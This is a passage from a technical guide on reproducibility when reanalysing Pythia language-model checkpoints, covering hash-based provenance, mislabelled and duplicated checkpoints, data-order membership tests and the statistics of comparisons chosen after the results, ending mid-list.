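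EleutherAI states on the model card that the "step143000" branch corresponds exactly to the checkpoint on "main". Pythia Paths compared the two branches of Pythia-70M-deduped and found that they resolve to different commits. The PyTorch weight files have the same digest on both branches, but the safetensors files, which store the weights in another format, have different digests.

The repository's history explains why the commits differ. In EleutherAI's *pythia-70m-deduped*, "main" is at commit e93a9fa, in which a conversion bot added a safetensors file some time after the PyTorch weights were uploaded. That extra commit is enough to give "main" a different hash. The same pattern appears in an older version of the model, EleutherAI's *pythia-70m-deduped-v0*. Its "step143000" branch is at commit 2dbd84a and has no safetensors file, while "main" is at fefff89, where the bot had added one. The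 configuration file also differs, at 567 bytes on one branch and 534 on the other.

The history doesn't explain the mismatch between the safetensors files, and the only evidence of the mismatch is Pythia Paths' report. The note suggests that later conversion or metadata work may have caused it. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number format and position of each table of weights. If a converter writes the tables in a different order, the digest changes even though every weight is the same.

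The size of the file suggests another harmless cause. The model has about 70.4 million weights at two bytes each, which comes to 141 MB, but the file on "main" takes 166 MB. The missing 25 MB is just what six tables of 2,048 by 2,048 one-byte entries would need:

$$2 \times (70.4 \times 10^{6}) + 6 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 166 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes.}$$

The model has six layers and reads at most 2,048 tokens, so these are almost certainly attention masks, which older software saved along with the weights. The masks contain no learned values. A converter that leaves them out would produce a smaller file with a different digest, but the model would be the same.

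To find out, a researcher can load both files and compare them table by table. If all the weights are equal, she can use either branch and note both digests. If some differ, she needs to know whether the cause is rounding or a different model. She should also note which format she loaded. Recent versions of Hugging Face's library prefer safetensors when both formats are available, so two people can load different files from the same commit.

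### What to record, and when

| When | Record | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Code commit and any uncommitted changes | The code that ran was not the published code |
| | Full configuration, with defaults filled in | Two runs differ in a setting nobody meant to vary |
| | Data version and order | A comparison of seeds also compares datasets |
| | Tokenizer files | The same text becomes different tokens |
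| | Seeds for weights, data order and other random choices | Supposedly independent runs share their randomness |
| | Step, batch size and tokens seen | A checkpoint sits at the wrong point on the time axis |
| | Parent checkpoint, if there was one | Two fine-tunes of one model count as independent models |
| Loading | Label, commit and digest of each file | A branch moved, or the download broke off |
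| | Library versions and hardware | A changed default looks like an effect |
| | Number format on disk and in memory | Rounding looks like a change in training |
| | Conversions of the weights | Activations differ although the predictions agree |
| With each result | Prompts, decoding settings and exclusions | Two scores come from different conditions |
| | Hook position (where in the network the activations were read) | The wrong layer gets the credit |
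| | Digest of cached activations and of the weights that produced them | The cache belongs to another checkpoint |
| | Digest and seed of each probe or sparse autoencoder, and its model | A probe meets a model it was not fitted to |
| | The output for every item | Nobody can re-score an average |

The training items are the most urgent, because only the people who train the model can record them. A configuration file lists only the values somebody wrote down, and the program fills in the rest. Pythia Paths reports that the configurations of Pythia-6.9B and 12B omitted one initialisation value, so these two models started from a different initialisation than the smaller ones. Anyone comparing model sizes across the suite has to account for this difference.

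Truong (2026) took two small precautions against errors of this kind in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, which resumed training from many checkpoints of a small transformer. The runs differed in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so he took its value from the restored optimizer state rather than the configuration file. He also derived each continuation's seed from the checkpoint's identity and the repeat number. Using the same list of seeds for every checkpoint would have given them all the same batches, but his statistics assumed that the checkpoints were independent.

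Step numbers are needed to date a change during training. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced how often models write "wait" before reconsidering a step. In a run of OLMo-3 7B trained by reinforcement learning, the share of these words followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Without step numbers, researchers could still have measured the first and last checkpoints, but they couldn't have dated the change. A series without step numbers can support a claim about individual checkpoints, but it should be left out of any headline figure about timing. The number in a branch name can also differ from the optimizer's step. In three early Pythia runs, the branch named "step1000" held the checkpoint from step 500.

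The number format is easy to overlook when loading a checkpoint. The fine-tuned 70M model takes 307 MB and the original takes 166 MB, which is consistent with storing four bytes per weight instead of two. Anyone comparing the two should load both at the same precision. Some interpretability libraries also rearrange the weights as they load them, for instance by folding a normalisation step into the next layer. The predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but a probe trained on the original activations may fail on the new ones.

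*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) shows that a parameter count won't identify a model. In a modified Qwen model, the optimizer's list of trainable parameters totalled 182,163,457, including 1,606,528 from an old component that the model no longer used. Shapiro reports both that total and the 180,556,929 active parameters. The saved dictionary contains 634 million numbers, but the program's model object contains only 498 million, because one large table appears in the file under two names.

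Run trackers collect some of the items automatically. For example, the page for one interpretability run on the tracking service Weights & Biases, *pythia-160m-deduped* (Levmckinney, 2023), lists the Git commit, the full command, Python 3.10.6 and an NVIDIA A10 graphics card. But the command identifies the model only as "EleutherAI/pythia-160m-deduped" and the data only as "val.jsonl". The commit identifies the exact code, but the weights could be any version that the model's "main" branch has ever pointed to. Many published evaluations have the same weakness. Pythia Paths found official test results for 27 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-70M-deduped, and all 27 files give a branch without a commit or digest.

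Decoding settings belong next to each result because they can affect it more than the choice of checkpoint. The last checkpoint in the OLMo-3 run wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. Kou and colleagues therefore compare rates only within a series at fixed settings. But they give two rates for Qwen3.5-4B after its post-training, 3.82 in a table and 1.68 in the text. The two may count different responses, since elsewhere they sometimes include only finished ones. Listing the output file and exclusions beside each number would have shown whether that explains the difference.

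A probe also needs a record of the exact model it was fitted to. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe for harmful prompts unchanged while they replaced the model under it. They had set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the usual measure of how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed. They pinned the revision of every model and compared the configuration files. Some pairs of models differed in vocabulary size or position encoding, which would be hard to discover later from the models' labels alone.

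### An example manifest

A manifest is a file that links a reported result to everything it came from. The manifest below is for the researcher who noticed that a part-of-speech probe does worse at layer 9 late in the training of Pythia-160M. It covers one seed, and all its hashes, versions and scores are invented.

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: no hash, version or score here is real
result:
  figure: layer9_seed1.pdf
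  values: {step10000: 93.1%, step143000: 90.2%}
  status: exploratory (layer chosen after seeing all twelve)
  source: {file: scores.csv, sha256: 5d0c...}
scores:
  per_token_output: {file: predictions.parquet, sha256: e91a...}
  probes: {file: probes.pt, sha256: 07bf..., seed: 11}
  excluded: none
code:
  commit: {start: 8e41b7c, end: 8e41b7c}
  uncommitted_changes: {start: none, end: none}
  command: python probe.py --config pos.yaml
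  config_sha256: a3f2...
  libraries: {torch: 2.9.1, transformers: 4.57.1}
activations:
  hook: output of block 9, counting from 0
  text: {file: pos_test.jsonl, sha256: 1c77...}
  tokenizer_sha256: 66d9...
  cache:
    - {sha256: 4be2..., from_weights: d35e...}
    - {sha256: b840..., from_weights: 2fa6...}
checkpoints:
  repository: EleutherAI/pythia-160m-seed1
  file: model.safetensors
  format: {on_disk: float16, in_memory: float32}
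  conversions: none
  versions:
    - {label: step10000, commit: 91ab3d7, sha256: d35e...}
    - {label: step143000, commit: c6024fa, sha256: 2fa6...}
```

Suppose a colleague doubts the 90.2%. He traces the figure to `scores.csv`, whose digest shows that nobody has edited it. The scores come from the file of predictions, so he can recompute the average without loading any model. If he gets 90.2% again, he next checks the activations. The digest recorded with the second cache, 2fa6..., matches the weights of step 143,000, so the researcher did not plot a leftover cache from step 10,000 by mistake. The colleague can then repeat the measurement using the commit and the configuration.

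When he does this with his own script, he gets 92.4%. The weights, text and tokenizer have the right digests, and his library versions match. But his script reads entry 9 of the list of hidden states that Hugging Face's library returns. Entry 0 holds the embeddings, before any block runs, so entry 9 is the output of block 8, and he has measured one layer too low. If the manifest had identified the layer only as "layer 9", the two of them might have attributed the difference to chance.

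The manifest doesn't cover how EleutherAI trained the model. It relies on the published code and model card for that, and the commit in each checkpoint entry at least identifies the version of the card the researcher saw.

### A published 57% that nobody can reproduce

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, audited their own evaluation and found that its record had failed in two ways. The same mistakes are easy to make when reanalysing a checkpoint, although their study isn't interpretability research. Their program, Tantular Cyber, looks for security holes in code and uses a small language model on the user's computer to explain them. They scored an explanation as grounded if every identifier and line number in it appeared in the evidence given to the model. By that measure, 57% of their model's explanations were grounded, compared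 with 95% for Qwen3 8B.

The first failure was that two models' weight files changed partway through the comparison. The models ran under Ollama, a program that serves language models locally, and Ollama automatically migrated these two to new weight files when it first loaded them. The first requests used the old files and the rest used the new ones. The test program had recorded digests only at the start, so the report listed files that had produced only some of the answers. For one of the two models, the new file was byte for byte the same as Tantular's own weights, so after the migration the test was comparing Tantular with itself.

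The other failure concerned the 57%. Ghifiardi and Rachman had not kept the individual answers from that run, so nobody can score them again. Their program looked up the code commit only when the run ended, and the run had begun before that commit existed, so the recorded commit can't have been the one checked out at the start. Git also reports whether a folder has uncommitted changes (the "dirty flag"), but the program discarded this information. The code that ran could have matched the commit, differed from it by a few edits, or been some earlier state.

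None of this shows that 57% was wrong. Saved answers exist from two other runs, and the share of grounded explanations in those ranged from 56% to 78%, depending on the prompt and settings. Because they are different runs, they can't confirm the 57% figure. Ghifiardi and Rachman now keep three kinds of result apart: the historical figure, re-scoring of stored answers, and a new baseline that they have yet to measure under stricter controls.

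A shorter prompt had seemed to raise grounding from 56% to 72%. The researchers rebuilt the 40 test findings from old commits and confirmed that the recorded rates matched. They then found that 8 of the 80 stored answers to the shorter prompt cited nothing, and that the original score had left those out. Counting them as failures lowers the 72% to 65%.

For the new baseline, they plan to record the digests before and after every response and to exclude the response if anything has changed. They will also record the commit and the dirty flag at the start and end of the run. An interpretability researcher whose own script loads the weights into memory usually needs only one check, at loading, because later changes to the file on disk don't affect the loaded copy. If a separate server holds the model, she needs to check before and after every response.

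### What hashes and signatures can't show

Matching hashes show that two people have the same files, but if `probe.py` contains an error, running the same commit will reproduce it. Catching the error takes a test with a known answer. Shapiro ran the scoring code on a simulated model that was right at every step, and trusted the code only if it gave that model full marks. Repeating a computation is a useful but weaker test. Truong ran the same continuation twice from three checkpoints and required every weight, optimizer value and output to match bit for bit, because two runs can differ slightly and still round to the same accuracy.

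A dataset's digest doesn't show that the description of the data is true. A file called "held-out sentences" has a valid SHA-256 digest even if half of its sentences were in the training set. A manifest also can't prove that somebody planned the analysis in advance. The word "exploratory" in the example is only the researcher's own statement, and the commit date comes from her computer's clock, which she can change.

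Digital signatures add a check on who published the files. The publisher hashes every file of a model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the steps before publication. It is a framework for signed statements about which process built a file and from which inputs. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, is a format for listing software components that now also covers models and datasets. All of these come from software security, where the main worry is tampering. They have no standard place to record the hook position or the reason for an exclusion, so a researcher still needs her own manifest.

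A publisher's signature would not have prevented the problems with the 57% result. Ollama created new weight files on the user's machine, which the signature would not have covered, and the missing answers and uncommitted changes were unrelated to who published the model. For Pythia-70M-deduped, valid signatures on both safetensors files would show that EleutherAI had approved them, but someone would still have to compare their weights.

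## Checking that a checkpoint is what its label says

A researcher can record the digest and commit of every file and still analyse the wrong model, because the publisher may have put the wrong weights under the label. This has happened several times with Pythia, where outsiders have found repeated files, copied files, a stray checkpoint and a model that was probably trained on the wrong data. That doesn't make Pythia worse than other suites, since EleutherAI published the data order and code along with the weights, which gives outsiders more to check than most publishers do.

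### The same 2.8B model at every step

W. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared the copies of Pythia-2.8B on the Hugging Face Hub and found five generations of repositories. Each generation has one model for the standard Pile and one for the deduplicated Pile, the version without near-duplicates. In February 2026 they were in this state:

| Generation | Repository for the standard Pile | Standard-Pile files | Deduplicated-Pile files |
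|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every step holds the last checkpoint of generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every step holds one model, nearly identical to the last deduplicated checkpoint | No fault noticed |
| 5 | pythia-2.8b | Weights in a single file: same fault as generation 4. Weights split over several files: copies of the deduplicated run at the same step | No fault noticed |

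People who request "pythia-2.8b" get generation 5. Anyone who loads the single file at steps 1,000 and 143,000 compares a model with itself, so every measurement is flat over training, which is odd enough for most people to investigate. The split files are more likely to mislead, because they change from step to step as in any real run. A researcher who used them to study deduplication would find that removing duplicates makes no difference to a 2.8B model at any point in training.

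Comparing digests reveals the repeated files. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of probes and steering in six sizes of Pythia, made this comparison compulsory with what it calls a content-hash gate. Before taking any measurements, the program hashed the weights of all 48 checkpoints, eight per model, and required every step of a run to have a different hash. Pythia-2.8B failed, so Xun discarded the records for those files and switched to a revision that passed. Checking file sizes or loading the model would not have exposed the fault.

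However, this rule only compares steps within one run, so the split files in generation 5 would pass it. The checkpoints of the deduplicated run all differ from one another, so their copies do too. To find such copies, a researcher has to compare the digests with those of the sibling repository, which she might otherwise never open if she is studying standard-Pile models. She can do this without downloading any weights, because the digests are in the Hub's pointer files, which total well under a megabyte for all 154 steps of both repositories. A match at step 0 doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, since two runs with the same seed may start from the same weights.

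Digests also miss a copy that differs even slightly from the original. The repeated model in generation 4 isn't byte for byte the same as the last deduplicated checkpoint, and Li noticed the resemblance only by comparing the weights themselves. Li put all the weights of each model into one long vector $\theta$ and computed the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\theta_a, \theta_b) = \frac{\theta_a \cdot \theta_b}{\lVert\theta_a\rVert\,\lVert\theta_b\rVert},$$

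which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99. The standard and deduplicated runs of generation 2, which really are separate, reach only 0.43 at their last step. So the repeated model almost certainly comes from the deduplicated run, perhaps from a slightly earlier step.

A similarity of 0.99 between checkpoints is strong evidence of copying late in training but no evidence of it at the start. At step 1,000, the two separate runs still had a similarity of 0.993, presumably because they had started from the same weights and had hardly moved. By step 16,000, their similarity had fallen to 0.476.

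### Which data did Pythia-2.8B-deduped train on?

The files of Pythia-2.8B-deduped appear sound, but their description is probably wrong. The first sign came from a test of model behaviour. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether one language model descends from another. They relied on the fact that a model remembers recent training text slightly better than text from long before. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of older writing survive under the new.)

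For Pythia, they drew 100,000 random sequences of 64 tokens from the training data and noted the step $t_i$ at which the run had used each sequence $x_i$. They then computed how probable the model $\mu$ finds each sequence, and divided by the probability from an independent reference model $\mu_0$, since some text is easier to predict for any model. The test statistic is the rank correlation between this ratio and the training order:

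$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right).$$

If the model trained in this order, later sequences should score higher and the correlation should be positive. If it didn't, the correlation should be zero apart from chance, because EleutherAI shuffled the data at random. The random shuffle also makes it possible to calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the model's training was unrelated to that order. The standard and deduplicated Piles contain much of the same text, so it would be hard to tell which one a model trained on by testing which text it knows, but their orders differ.

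| Model | p-value, standard order | p-value, deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia-12B-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |

Pythia-2.8B-deduped shows traces of the standard training-data order but none of the deduplicated order (p = 0.91). A weak test is unlikely to explain the missing traces, because the same test easily detects the deduplicated order in the other deduplicated models. The effect is tiny, since with 100,000 sequences a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05.

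The last row of the table is a weaker control than it looks. According to Li, the repository "pythia-2.8b" contains copies and near-copies of the deduplicated run. If it already did when Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their test, they measured nearly the same model twice, which would explain why the two p-values are so close. The early version of the deduplicated model, Pythia-2.8B-deduped-v0, is the better comparison.

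Li tested the suspicion more directly by retraining. A run on the right data should end up closer to the published checkpoints than a run on the wrong data. To rule out differences in the initial weights, Li started each run from the published step 0 of the deduplicated model in generation 4. Li did one run on each version of the Pile and measured how far each result was from the published weights.

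| GPUs | Rounds per step | Similarity, standard | Similarity, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Distance, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The standard Pile comes closer in every row. A gap of 0.000002 between the similarities looks negligible, but the scale is misleading. For two vectors of about the same length at a distance $d$ from each other,

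$$\cos(\theta_a, \theta_b) \approx 1 - \frac{d^2}{2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

A similarity of 0.999992 at a distance of 2.72 implies that the weight vector has a length of about 680, so even the worse reproductions miss by well under 1% of that length. All of these models started from the same weights and moved only a little, so the similarity stays near 1 whatever data they were trained on. The distances show the difference better, and in the middle row the run on the standard Pile ends about 9% closer.

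None of the runs matched the published weights bit for bit. EleutherAI had trained on 64 GPUs, each of which processed its share of a batch at once. Li had at most 16, so each GPU processed its share in several rounds and added up the results. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the differences build up over training. Li got this explanation from Claude, an AI model, but it fits the table, in which runs with more rounds have larger distances. Changing the type of GPU, the library versions or the implementation of attention changed the distance by at most 0.03. The number of rounds affected the distance far more than the choice of data did, so only distances in the same row can be compared.

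As a control, Li repeated the experiment with Pythia-70M-deduped, the one case where the training data was already known. The method gave the right answer, with the deduplicated Pile closer at step 128 (a distance of 3.89 against 5.06) and at later steps up to 1,000, where Li stopped.

Another of Li's experiments on the 70M model weakens this a little. Li fed it the deduplicated data in three different orders. Two gave almost the same distance at step 128, 3.89 and 3.93, although at most one can be the order EleutherAI used. The third gave 5.14, which is worse than the standard Pile gave. The distance evidently depends on something besides whether the model saw the right batches, but it isn't clear what. Li calls the evidence about the 2.8B model "convincing but not conclusive", which seems right for the retraining evidence alone. The memory test makes the case much stronger because it uses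 a different trace of training, and the final weights instead of the first few steps.

If both findings are right, the retrained suite's public files at 2.8B contain one run on the standard Pile under two names, and no deduplicated run. Anyone studying deduplication at this size should use the v0 models. The list of changes on the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* suggests that the v0 and retrained models differ little otherwise at 2.8B. The new batch size affected only the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, and the new minimum learning rate affected only the 6.9B and 12B models. The remaining changes at 2.8B are the extra early checkpoints and a faster implementation of attention, which made no measurable difference in Li's runs.

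### Testing descent by behaviour

The memory test also works on fine-tuned models, so researchers can use it to check whether a model organism comes from the base model named on its label. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but four. Those four had 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size they tried, and most of them had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model came from a different base model, because the model may have lost too much of the memory that the test relies on.

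Similar outputs are poor evidence that one model was derived from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its own fine-tuned version. A test based on the order of the training data avoids this problem because that order is random and specific to one run.

The test needs the publisher's data order, which EleutherAI provides and many companies don't, but it takes little compute. Passing 6.4 million tokens through a Pythia model takes about as much arithmetic as one training step of that model. The test has less power on small models because they memorise less of their training data.

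### Pythia-14M and 31M change places

EleutherAI has confirmed that its smallest Pythia models were also trained on data that didn't match their labels. According to its model cards for *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M*, the models available under those names before 27 February 2026 had been trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI has moved them to new addresses ending in "-deduped" and replaced them with models trained on the standard Pile.

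PolyPythias uses the original Pythia models as seed 0. Pythia Paths looked up the stored evaluations of seed 0 at 14M and 31M parameters. The files date from July 2024 and record commits that now belong to the repositories for models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile, so at these two sizes seed 0 differs from the others in its training data as well as its random choices.

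The effect is limited because only nine of the 45 pairs formed by ten seeds include seed 0. If the different data made seed 0's answers less like the others', the average agreement between seeds at 14M and 31M came out a little too low. Dropping seed 0 leaves 36 valid pairs. The three larger sizes don't have this problem, and both of the outlier runs that van der Wal and colleagues reported are 410M models.

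Comparing digests across steps would not have exposed this error, because the files were intact checkpoints of a real run. A recorded commit shows which model someone used. Without one, the model has to be inferred from the date. A script that loads "EleutherAI/pythia-14m" by name got the deduplicated model in January 2026 and now gets the standard one, with no warning. A script that requests the old commit at the old address should stop with an error, which is much better than silently loading a different model.

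EleutherAI's correction doesn't change copies on other people's pages. One of these, *pythia-31m (fp32)*, is a higher-precision copy whose configuration file lists a 2023 version of Hugging Face's library, so it probably holds the deduplicated model, though someone would have to compare the weights to be sure. The official cards are also still inconsistent. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the model that moved, still states that no version for the standard Pile exists.

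### A stray checkpoint in Pythia-1B

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, asked how well a model's recent weight changes predict the next ones. They measured how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and found that, in Pythia-1B, the weights labelled step 116,000 are far from those at steps 115,000 and 117,000, which are close to each other. They conclude that the file holds a state from a different run. It is also the only checkpoint of this model that came through a different export process, and it has been wrong since the first upload.

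Hashing wouldn't have caught this error either, because the stray file's hash differs from those of its neighbours, as a correct checkpoint's would. If the file comes from a healthy run of the same size, its loss may look normal too. The error does show up in $d(a,b)$, the distance between the weights at steps $a$ and $b$. In a sound run, $d(115{,}000,\ 117{,}000)$ is usually larger than either $d(115{,}000,\ 116{,}000)$ or $d(116{,}000,\ 117{,}000)$. If the checkpoint at step 116,000 comes from another run, both of the shorter distances jump while the longer one stays normal.

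The effect of one bad file depends on the analysis. Each of Wang and colleagues' measurements needed the five preceding changes in the weights and one later checkpoint, so the bad file spoiled seven of their 123 measurement points at every forecasting distance. It would not affect an analysis that only compares step 1,000 with step 143,000.

### Step labels and initial weights

The early v0 Pythia models at 160M, 410M and 1.4B trained on batches of about four million tokens, twice as large as those of the other sizes, and took 71,500 steps instead of 143,000. EleutherAI explains in the project's README that it renamed these checkpoints to line up with those of the other models. In these three runs, the checkpoint labelled "step1000" was therefore saved at step 500, when the model had seen as many tokens as the other sizes had at step 1,000.

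So the labels correctly track tokens seen but are off by a factor of two as counts of weight updates. This would affect a claim about how many updates a circuit needs to form. The batch size in the configuration reveals the discrepancy, as does the optimizer's step counter where the optimizer state is available. The two versions can also be told apart quickly because only the retrained suite has checkpoints at step 0 and at powers of two up to 512.

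The missing initialisation value at 6.9B and 12B affects the retrained suite. Its effect should be visible at step 0, before any training, in a comparison of each layer's weight spread with that of the smaller models. If a pattern appears only from 6.9B upward, the different initialisation is a possible cause. It can't alone explain the link between term frequency and accuracy that Biderman and colleagues reported, because that link was already present at 2.8B.

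A related mistake, possible at any model size, is to treat a freshly initialised model as equivalent to the step 0 checkpoint. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, Hugging Face Hub user jacobpfau reports that building an untrained Pythia-70M from its configuration with Hugging Face's library gives quite different starting weights from EleutherAI's. Researchers who need an untrained baseline for a probe should therefore load the step 0 checkpoint.

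### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Collect the digests of every step from the Hub, for the run itself and for its siblings: the other version of the data, the other seeds and the v0 model. Sort the list and look for repeats. Apart from step 0, there should be none.

2. Read the configuration. The number of layers, the width and the total number of weights should agree with the model card, and the batch size should agree with the step labels. Compare the file with those of neighbouring sizes too, since a missing line is easier to spot side by side.

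3. Measure the loss at a few steps and compare it with known values. Wang and colleagues list public training logs for the sizes from 70M to 1.4B, but found none for 14M and 31M. A large mismatch points to the wrong step, the wrong size or a faulty conversion. A match is weaker evidence, because even a run with a different seed can have nearly the same loss, as Dahiya and Blondin found with their rerun of Pythia-160M.

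4. Compute the distance from each checkpoint to the next one and to the one after that. This requires downloading the series, which takes 54 GB for Pythia-160M and 311 GB for Pythia-1B. After that, comparing a single large table of weights per checkpoint should be enough to find a stray one.

5. Reproduce one published number, preferably one that varies between runs. For Pythia-160M, the 31.7% accuracy that Dahiya and Blondin measured at step 2,000 is a good choice, because the depth of that dip varies so much between runs that most of the wrong ones would give a clearly different result. The benchmark scores of finished models are less useful here because they barely change with the seed.

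A model trained on the wrong data could pass all five checks. It would even match the published number if that number came from the same mislabelled file. When the conclusion depends on the training data, the memory test is worth running.

### Papers that used the affected files

| Files | State | How to read older results |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and 31M | Replaced on 27 February 2026 | Assume the deduplicated Pile unless a commit shows otherwise |
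| Pythia-2.8B | Li reported that repairs had begun, so check the digests before use | Distrust changes over training and comparisons with the deduplicated model |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | Weights sound, data description probably wrong | Read as a standard-Pile model |
| Pythia-1B, step 116,000 | Wrong since the first upload | Drop this step and anything computed from it |
| v0 at 160M, 410M and 1.4B | Labels count tokens by design | Halve the label to get the number of updates |
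| Pythia-6.9B and 12B | Only retraining would remove the difference | Be careful with effects that begin at 6.9B |

Pythia-2.8B may have taken some time to repair. Xun cites a user who reported on 6 March 2026, more than a week after Li's post, that early checkpoints of this model were still identical.

A paper that used one of these models may still have valid results. Suppose a paper identified an attention head in the last checkpoint of "pythia-2.8b" and showed by ablation what it does. That finding stands, because the weights came from a real, fully trained model, and probably one trained on the standard Pile after all. If the paper instead followed the head through training, the result depends on which files the authors loaded. Single files would have given the same value at every step, while split files would have given a real training curve, but for the run published as deduplicated.

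The published numbers sometimes show which files a team used. If a table gives exactly the same values for Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B-deduped at several steps, the two columns almost certainly come from the same weights. Otherwise, it is simplest to ask the authors for their commits or digests. If they kept neither, rerunning the analysis at one step with the correct weights and comparing the result with the paper takes little time and is fairer than assuming they used the wrong files.

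## How comparisons chosen after the results mislead

Chance can mislead a reanalysis even when there is nothing wrong with the checkpoint files. Every measurement includes some random error, so a researcher who looks at many measurements and reports the most striking one has usually picked one that chance made larger.

Take the researcher who trained part-of-speech probes on seeds 1 to 3 of Pythia-160M and saw accuracy at layer 9 fall between steps 10,000 and 143,000 in all three. Three seeds out of three sounds convincing. But suppose nothing real happens to any layer between those steps, so that in each seed a layer's accuracy is as likely to fall a little as to rise a little. A particular layer then falls in all three seeds one time in eight. If the twelve layers vary independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

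$$1 - (7/8)^{12} \approx 0.80.$$

So the agreement between seeds is weak evidence. The size of the drop could be better evidence, but only if the drop is larger than the biggest one that chance tends to produce among twelve layers.

### How many comparisons were possible

She chose more than the layer. The table lists options that she might reasonably have considered.

| Choice | Options | Number |
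|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Step 143,000 against one of five earlier steps | 5 |
| Layer | Any of the twelve | 12 |
| Component | Attention output, feed-forward output or the layer's total output | 3 |
| Prompt set | News or fiction | 2 |
| Metric | Accuracy, or the probability given to the right label | 2 |
| Threshold | Count changes of at least one point, or at least two | 2 |
| Baseline | The checkpoint at step 0, or shuffled labels | 2 |
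| Seeds | All of them, or all but an odd-looking one | 2 |

None of these would look strange in a paper, and together they allow 5 × 12 × 3 × 2⁵ = 5,760 comparisons. Many of the comparisons give almost the same answer, for instance because neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so they don't amount to 5,760 separate chances of a fluke.

The choice of metric can change a conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ranking of components can flip when researchers measure probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose ablating head A lowers the right answer's logit by 1 on prompts where the model was 98% sure of it, and ablating head B lowers it by 0.5 on prompts where the model was undecided between two answers. Head A matters twice as much when measured by logits,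 but ablating it lowers the right answer's probability by only about 3 percentage points (98% to 95%), compared with about 12 (50% to 38%) for head B.

Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A later study found each partly right, but the two original studies used experimental methods too different for a direct comparison. In other cases, several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well, and the one the researcher reports depends on where they looked.

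A method may even find a pattern where none exists. Lan and colleagues list failing to test a method on a random model or on scrambled labels, where the apparent finding should get much worse, as one of the field's common pitfalls.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose a test gives a false positive with probability $\alpha$ when there is no effect. It then avoids one with probability $1-\alpha$, and $m$ independent tests all avoid one with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. So

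$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

At the usual 5% level, twelve tests give at least one false positive 46% of the time. For 48 tests the chance is

$$1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 0.91.$$

On average, 48 such tests produce 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false positives. This average holds even if the tests depend on one another, but the 91% chance of at least one false positive assumes that they are independent. If all 48 were copies of one test, there would be a 5% chance that all of them were false positives and a 95% chance that none were. Tests on neighbouring layers or checkpoints fall between independent tests and exact copies. The chance of at least one false positive is then below 91%, but false positives tend to come in groups, which are easily mistaken for confirmation.

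### Running only one test doesn't help

Choosing which layer to test after seeing the results raises the risk of a false positive, even if the researcher runs only one test, early against late at layer 9. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, so it depends on what she would have done with different data. If accuracy had dropped at layer 4, she would have tested layer 4. If she always tests whichever layer changes most, her single test gives a false positive whenever a test at any of the twelve layers would have, which is 46% of the time.

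In their notation, $T$ is the test, $y$ the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices in the analysis. They distinguish four procedures:

- $T(y)$: only one test is possible.
- $T(y;\phi)$: the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have made other choices with other data.
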